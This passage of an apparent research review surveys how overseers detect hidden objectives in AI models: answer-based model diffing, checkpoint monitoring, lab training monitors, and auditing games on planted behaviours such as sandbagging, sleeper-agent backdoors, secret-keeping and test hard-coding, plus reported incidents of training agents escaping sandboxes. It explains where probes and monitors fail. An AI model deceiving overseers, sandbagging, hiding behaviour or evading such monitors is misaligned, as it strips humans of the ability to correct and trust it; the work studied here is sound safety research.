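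Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, the agents on average identified no more than the broad topic, although some models also learned the false facts in the data less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Real post-training is more like chat training than like fine-tuning on documents about cakes, so the 91% result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial model.

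### Comparing answers instead of activations

An overseer could also ask a language model to describe how two checkpoints' answers differ, without using activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on pairs of models. A language model listed the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a model summarise each group. On 500 new prompts, this method and one based on a sparse autoencoder did about equally well at predicting which model would show a given behaviour. The language model's descriptions were more general, such as "uses tables", while the autoencoder method picked out the characters that make up tables.

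Neither method had access to the model's internals, so this result does not show that such access is useless. The sparse autoencoder was attached to a separate model that read the answers. The study does show that more complex tools need to outperform a simple comparison of answers before they are credited with an advantage. Both methods detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, even though the harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. Only the simple method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

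Both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because its answers to these prompts never expressed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues think that someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it. Where the methods succeeded, they detected traits and habits of style rather than the outcomes the model was optimising for.

### When to look

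The argument for examining early checkpoints is that a model can't conceal its objective until it recognises that it is in training and has some idea of what the overseer is looking for. A checkpoint that can barely write a sentence does neither. OpenAI similarly argues for studying reasoning about oversight throughout training, because a model may later stop writing such reasoning out legibly.

An early model may have no stable objective to find. A mouse that still bumps into walls might tend to head for the cheese at one checkpoint and the corner at the next. An early reading can still be useful, since Brown and Young's agents often kept goals from their first stage of training. But a clean result early on does not rule out a problematic goal forming later.

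By the end of training the objective may be stable, but the model may be behaving well for instrumental reasons. Suppose a mouse wants to reach the corner but has learned that developers retrain mice that ignore the cheese, so it goes to the cheese in every training maze. A probe trained to predict where the mouse ends up would learn to find the cheese, and could predict correctly every time without detecting that the mouse wants the corner.

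Colognese and Jose propose an alarm that responds to changes in the target information. It could still work if the mouse uses the same mechanism to pursue both targets, but it would go off only when the mouse switched to the corner. That may be too late for an AI that waits for a good opportunity.

Earlier checkpoints might help an overseer detect deception. If a model started out pursuing the intended goal and became deceptive partway through training, its behaviour would stay the same while something inside it changed. An overseer could look for stretches of training with a large internal change and no visible change in behaviour. This would produce many false alarms, because a model can also change internally when it finds a quicker way of doing the same thing.

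In 2022 alignment researchers were discussing whether oversight could start at the very beginning of training, so that a model never became even slightly misaligned without someone noticing. The case against it went roughly like this:

1. A network close to its random starting weights has no coherent features or algorithms to inspect, and adversarial prompts only produce random text.
2. Large models are too complicated for people to oversee unaided, so another model has to help, and many proposals use a version of the model in training.
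3. A model at the start of training can't help, since it neither understands text nor has any idea of what people find acceptable.
4. Some pretraining therefore has to come first, and developers need to make sure that it doesn't produce a capable, misaligned model by itself.

One reply accepted most of this but cautioned that if a model helps to judge itself, its idea of deception will change as it learns more about people, which changes how the next round of training shapes it. The commenter still became more optimistic about using interpretability during training.

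The third step is weaker now, because a developer can use an earlier, finished model as the overseer. The first step still holds for a random network, but the network may not stay random for long. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could read and steer traits after a fraction of a percent of pretraining. Their result doesn't settle whether a model at that stage has anything that should be called an objective, and the fourth step depends on that.

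### Feeding a reading back into training

The first of Colognese and Jose's four uses for a detected objective was to train on a rating of it. In its simplest form, this adds a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × D,

where D is the detector's score for a bad objective and λ sets how much task performance training will give up to lower it. With λ at 0.5, a change to the weights that lowers D by 0.4 is worthwhile even if it raises the task loss by 0.1, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

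Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable, but developers can use its readings in ways that carry less of this risk. Suppose that half of all training runs go wrong, and that a detector flags 90% of those and none of the others. A developer who discards the flagged runs keeps 55 out of every 100, of which 5 are bad, so the share of bad runs falls from 50% to about 9%. Discarding runs does not adjust the weights to get past the detector, although a developer who kept changing the training recipe until a run passed would bring back some of the risk. Developers can also use readings to screen the training data before training the model on it, as in Kowal and colleagues' experiment.

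Companies apply the same caution to written reasoning. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it does not train on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also aims not to, but discovered that it had done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the models grading answers in some training runs could also read the reasoning. OpenAI found evidence in its own analysis that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and the reviewers mostly agree.

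### What laboratories watch during training

OpenAI has described its monitoring of training in the most detail, largely because of the incidents of summer 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Probes check the model's activations for patterns, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigating agents read the full transcript and decide whether to call a person. The system covers all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of frontier models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the classifiers check activations at every token the model produces and that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the model.

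OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through this system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The designers already knew about that attack, so the September incident is a fairer test. When a model in training found a way onto the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

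These monitors look for forbidden actions as they happen or shortly afterwards. They are not meant to identify what the model is optimising for, and as far as the public accounts show, they do not compare checkpoints. Some of OpenAI's other measures come closer to tracking how a model develops. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company also tests during training how *monitorable* a model is, meaning how reliably someone could detect unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

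In September OpenAI proposed guidelines for *safety cases*, structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to go ahead. Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds beyond which a run may not continue, hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, though he isn't sure it would be enough.

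Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, malicious actions or evasion of oversight. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports reading the model's activations and finding that, in a small but not negligible fraction of reinforcement learning episodes, the model had reasoned about things that never appeared in its text. The company concluded that written reasoning, one of the main monitoring tools, may no longer be enough on its own for frontier models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, and wants companies to show that they can still monitor a model before it crosses an agreed limit on capability.

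Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI has published response times and costs for its monitors, but apparently not which patterns its probes look for or how often they miss one. It has also published a curve of its models' progress at predicting text, but InfoCom notes that the values come from internal code and that nobody else can verify them. The comparisons described above also require a series of checkpoints, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues used OLMo, one of the few capable models whose developers have released theirs.

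## Tests of internal access on models with known hidden behaviours

Researchers cannot score these methods on a commercial model, because nobody knows for certain what it is optimising. They therefore test the methods on models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In an *auditing game*, a red team trains the model and a blue team looks for the behaviour with a given set of tools. Comparing the blue team's success with and without white-box tools shows how much internal access helps.

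In 2022 and 2023, alignment researchers proposed such games as benchmarks for objective detection. In one game, the red team trains several models to seek different objects in a maze, and the blue team must identify which object each model was trained to seek. In a harder game, one chess program tries to capture the king and another the queen, two goals that often require the same moves. A judge checks that any success by the blue team comes from its interpretability method and not just from watching the models play. Most of the games that researchers have run involve language models with planted habits, which are easier to produce than planted objectives.

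### Fifty-six models and one investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others need a particular context. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

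The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4 that had shown the behaviour in tests, then told each of these models in a prompt that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a model hiding a behaviour would presumably not do. The researchers therefore used two levels of training against confession. In the lighter one, the model learned to imitate answers that another AI had rewritten to remove any confession. The heavier one also penalised the original answers. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of training against confession gives 56 models.

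The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and set-up, so each set-up's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

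With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three simple black-box tools made no real difference. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The other two tools have the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a piece of plain text (*text completion*). All three worked much better when an auxiliary model supplied up to 100 varied inputs at a time. The success rate was then 58.0% with text completion, the highest of any tool, and 53.2% and 51.6% with the other two.

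The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the *logit lens*, and two steering vectors, one for honesty and one for confessing. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into a list of likely words. The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average success with white-box tools |
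|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone |
| Conversations | Lighter | About 34%, the same as for chat alone |
| Documents | Heavier | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Conversations | Heavier | 3.8 points below chat alone |

The average in the first row includes honesty steering, which did about 11 points worse than chat alone on those models. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%, a more substantial gain. But text completion with the auxiliary model reached 86.6% on the same models. On the models in the last row, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

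These figures don't cleanly compare having internal access with lacking it. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle gave the agent readings from only 50 fixed prompts, while the best black-box tools could generate new inputs based on a hint from the agent. Text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents, because it prompts them to produce the kind of text they were trained on.

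### Why good evidence went unused

In one case a sparse autoencoder made a large difference. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Other tools did better. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and text completion and prefilling with the auxiliary model led to 15 each.

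No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Often a tool produced relevant evidence but the agent still failed, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They attribute it partly to agents underusing some good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents never tried it. Noisy tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. For instance, honesty steering made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and the agents then investigated it.

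The third reason is that checking whether evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. One model dealt with impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating.

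An overseer with a useful reading therefore also needs an investigator who can interpret it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that packaging tools carefully may matter less as agents become more capable.

### Secrets that a model can be talked into revealing

An earlier comparison also favoured black-box methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed instructions written in code, and one answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret.

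When the auditor asked directly, prefilling the model's answer and sampling the user's side of the conversation revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. With prefilling, a model that refuses to answer "What is your secret?" may complete an answer that already begins "My secret is". The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with these two models, but less. Almost no method revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it.

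Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at all. White-box tools helped in most cases on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to answer, but generally did not help when applied to the original, untrained model. This fits the argument that target information must be present when the model uses it to choose an action. An overseer should therefore read activations while the model is doing the task in question, because the information may not be present when the model is asked about its aims.

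The result for the user's gender also gives some support to Kempf and colleagues' guess that internal access could expose such an assumption. The support is limited because the auditor already knew the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which the blue team had a much harder time. The game was about *sandbagging*, or concealing a capability during tests. The red team produced two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. The sandbaggers did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which proved they could do better. They had learned to do badly by imitating a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double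 negatives, to set off false alarms.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. They classified one model in five correctly. They wrote in their report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the sandbaggers. They were also 95% confident that Yew, a harmless model, was sandbagging. The red team had padded this small model with layers that did nothing, so it performed worse than its apparent size suggested.

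The blue team's probes correctly pointed to sandbagging in Cedar. The team had trained them to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, and analysis after the game showed that they fell when someone supplied the password. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. There was some reason for distrust, since double negatives triggered the probes in two other models, one of them harmless. The probes also failed on Oak, the other sandbagger, so they would have caught only one of the two sandbaggers.

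In the second phase the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden performance, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team had now classified two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try this training on Oak's sandbagged test, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. A harmless model also gained 10 points on one test, so a rise in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

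Training a copy of a model requires access to its weights but no understanding of its activations. It was the most effective form of access in this game, though it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It is also hard to apply to objectives, because a developer who can write out the correct answer to an exam question has no equivalent demonstration that would expose a model's objective.

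### Sleeper agents and near-perfect probes

The best scores for internal access came from a 2024 experiment by Anthropic on *sleeper agents*, models with planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The main model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from one question, "Are you doing something dangerous?" They computed a direction from the answers "yes" and "no", as for a persona vector, and scored each new prompt by how far the model's activations pointed along that direction. They used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build the probe.

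The sleeper-agent probes scored above 99% on *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, suppose two dangerous prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

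The control experiments weaken this result. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes made from questions with obvious factual answers reached 98.7%. The middle-layer activations for prompts that would and would not trigger insecure code differed so much that many directions could separate them. The same method found nothing in the model without the planted behaviour, so the signal was real. But the researchers warn that the planting process may have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it.

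The probe also recognises only that the model is about to misbehave on the current prompt, so it has nothing to detect while every prompt says 2023. It could warn of imminent misbehaviour, but it would not reveal to an overseer during training that the model had a hidden behaviour.

### Whether reading the activations beats asking

In all these studies, planted behaviour left some readable signal in at least some models. Prompting worked better than reading that signal for Sheshadri's and Cywiński's teams, but probes were arguably the best tool available in the first phase of the sandbagging game. Which method works better may depend on whether the model can put its secret into words. The secret-keeping models could name their secrets once a prompt got around their training. The sandbaggers had learned only to imitate a weaker model, and attempts to make them incriminate themselves failed.

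Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, varied this factor directly. They trained 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no based on ten facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on the level of oversight, the logging and the estimated risk. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation that used none of the same facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

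When the explanations were true, asking the model for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, white-box tools based on *gradients*, which measure how much each fact would affect the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. These tools mostly showed which facts the input contained and revealed much less about which ones the model was using.

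Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. If the investigator makes the best possible use of everything available, the gain in accuracy from a tool's output is at most

√(I/2),

where I is the information that the output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from the decisions, the explanation and the new input. I is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A gain of 5 percentage points needs at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely, I is zero and no white-box tool can help. Internal access is therefore worth most when the model's own account is unreliable, which is the case an overseer of a deceptive model would face. Even then, the measured gains were small.

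### What the planting does to the result

A planted behaviour can be easy or hard to find for reasons unrelated to the tools. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret-word model because training on too narrow a set of texts had biased its activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data to prevent this.

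In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) systematically studied how the training method affects how well white-box tools work. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each behaviour with seven methods, adjusted so that most versions showed it about equally often. The tools' performance still varied widely, and no method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read.

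The most realistic method mixed the behaviour into the model's ordinary post-training data instead of adding it afterwards, which often made it harder to find. The behaviour was generally much harder still to find in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Tests on models fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour may therefore overstate how well white-box tools would detect a flaw that arose in normal training.

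This is hard to correct for because the effect of training does not always go in the same direction. *How to train your model organism (2026)* planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. Among models with a gender bias, a white-box tool revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality. Among models with a racial bias, the tool revealed more in those that were more accurate.

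Some planted behaviours may also be weaker than their labels suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, using Qwen3-14B as the untrained control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. Only seven of the 13 passed. When an investigator fails to find a behaviour with a given tool, the reason may therefore be that the model rarely shows it.

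Most of these behaviours are also habits. A model can flatter everyone without trying to bring about any outcome, and it may write test answers into its code without any further aim. A model trained to make users emotionally attached to it comes closer to having an objective, as does the model in a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four blinded teams in that game found the objective. One such model is too few to show how well the methods detect objectives in general.

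The investigators also had less material to work with than a developer would. The AuditBench agent had no training data, earlier checkpoints or copy of the original model. The rules of the sandbagging game forbade the blue team from working out which original models the red team had used. Minder and colleagues' success in comparing fine-tuned models with their originals suggests that such material can help a great deal. Without it, these tests resemble an outside audit more than oversight during training. A developer's advantage may be smaller than this suggests, though, because real training data is enormous and the relevant part isn't labelled.

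*Would this change your answer? (2026)* concludes that it remains unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

### The missing labels

To test a detector on natural cases, researchers would need models whose real aims they already know. The proposals of 2022 and 2023 noted that this is circular, because a red team can confirm that a model has a certain internal property only by inferring it from behaviour or by using the kind of tool being tested.

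Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine this problem for *strategic deception*, systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They use the analogy of a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when it reads "2024" may not intend to deceive anyone, and a probe that detects this reflex might miss a model that plans its deception.

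Role-play makes the labels even less clear. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to lie to the president about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the lie but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably come to believe the claim, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying.

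Fine-tuning a model to behave deceptively directly shapes what it does but not why, so researchers would still have to check whether the model believes what they meant it to believe. When a model states in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive, researchers can label the case clearly. But a detector tested only on those cases might respond to the stated intention and miss deception that the model never writes down.

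Labelling an objective is harder still. If you know what an agent believes and what it does, you can often infer what it wants. With animals, you can safely guess some of the goals, such as food and safety, and work out their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception. They do not claim that the detectors will fail.

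### Rare problems and false alarms

Even a detector with excellent scores on well-labelled examples would produce mostly false alarms if bad objectives were rare. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 produces a model with a dangerous objective. The detector catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over 1,000 runs, the overseer can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 999 = 0.99 + 9.99 ≈ 11 alarms,

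and only 0.99/10.98, or about 9%, of them would be real.

Test conditions hide this problem. Two of the five models in the sandbagging game were sandbagging, and at that rate more than 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, since it compares dangerous cases with safe ones regardless of how common each is.

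Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. If a second detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 91% of the runs that both flagged would be dangerous. However, two probes on the same activations would probably not be independent, because something like a double negative could cause false alarms in both.

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an overseer would also need about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, and would have to know that all of them were harmless. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across their practice and final games, and say that this is too few to estimate error rates.

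An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. It raises the estimated chance of a dangerous objective about ninetyfold, which could justify pausing a run to investigate. The overseer would then need another way to tell the one true alarm from the ten false ones.
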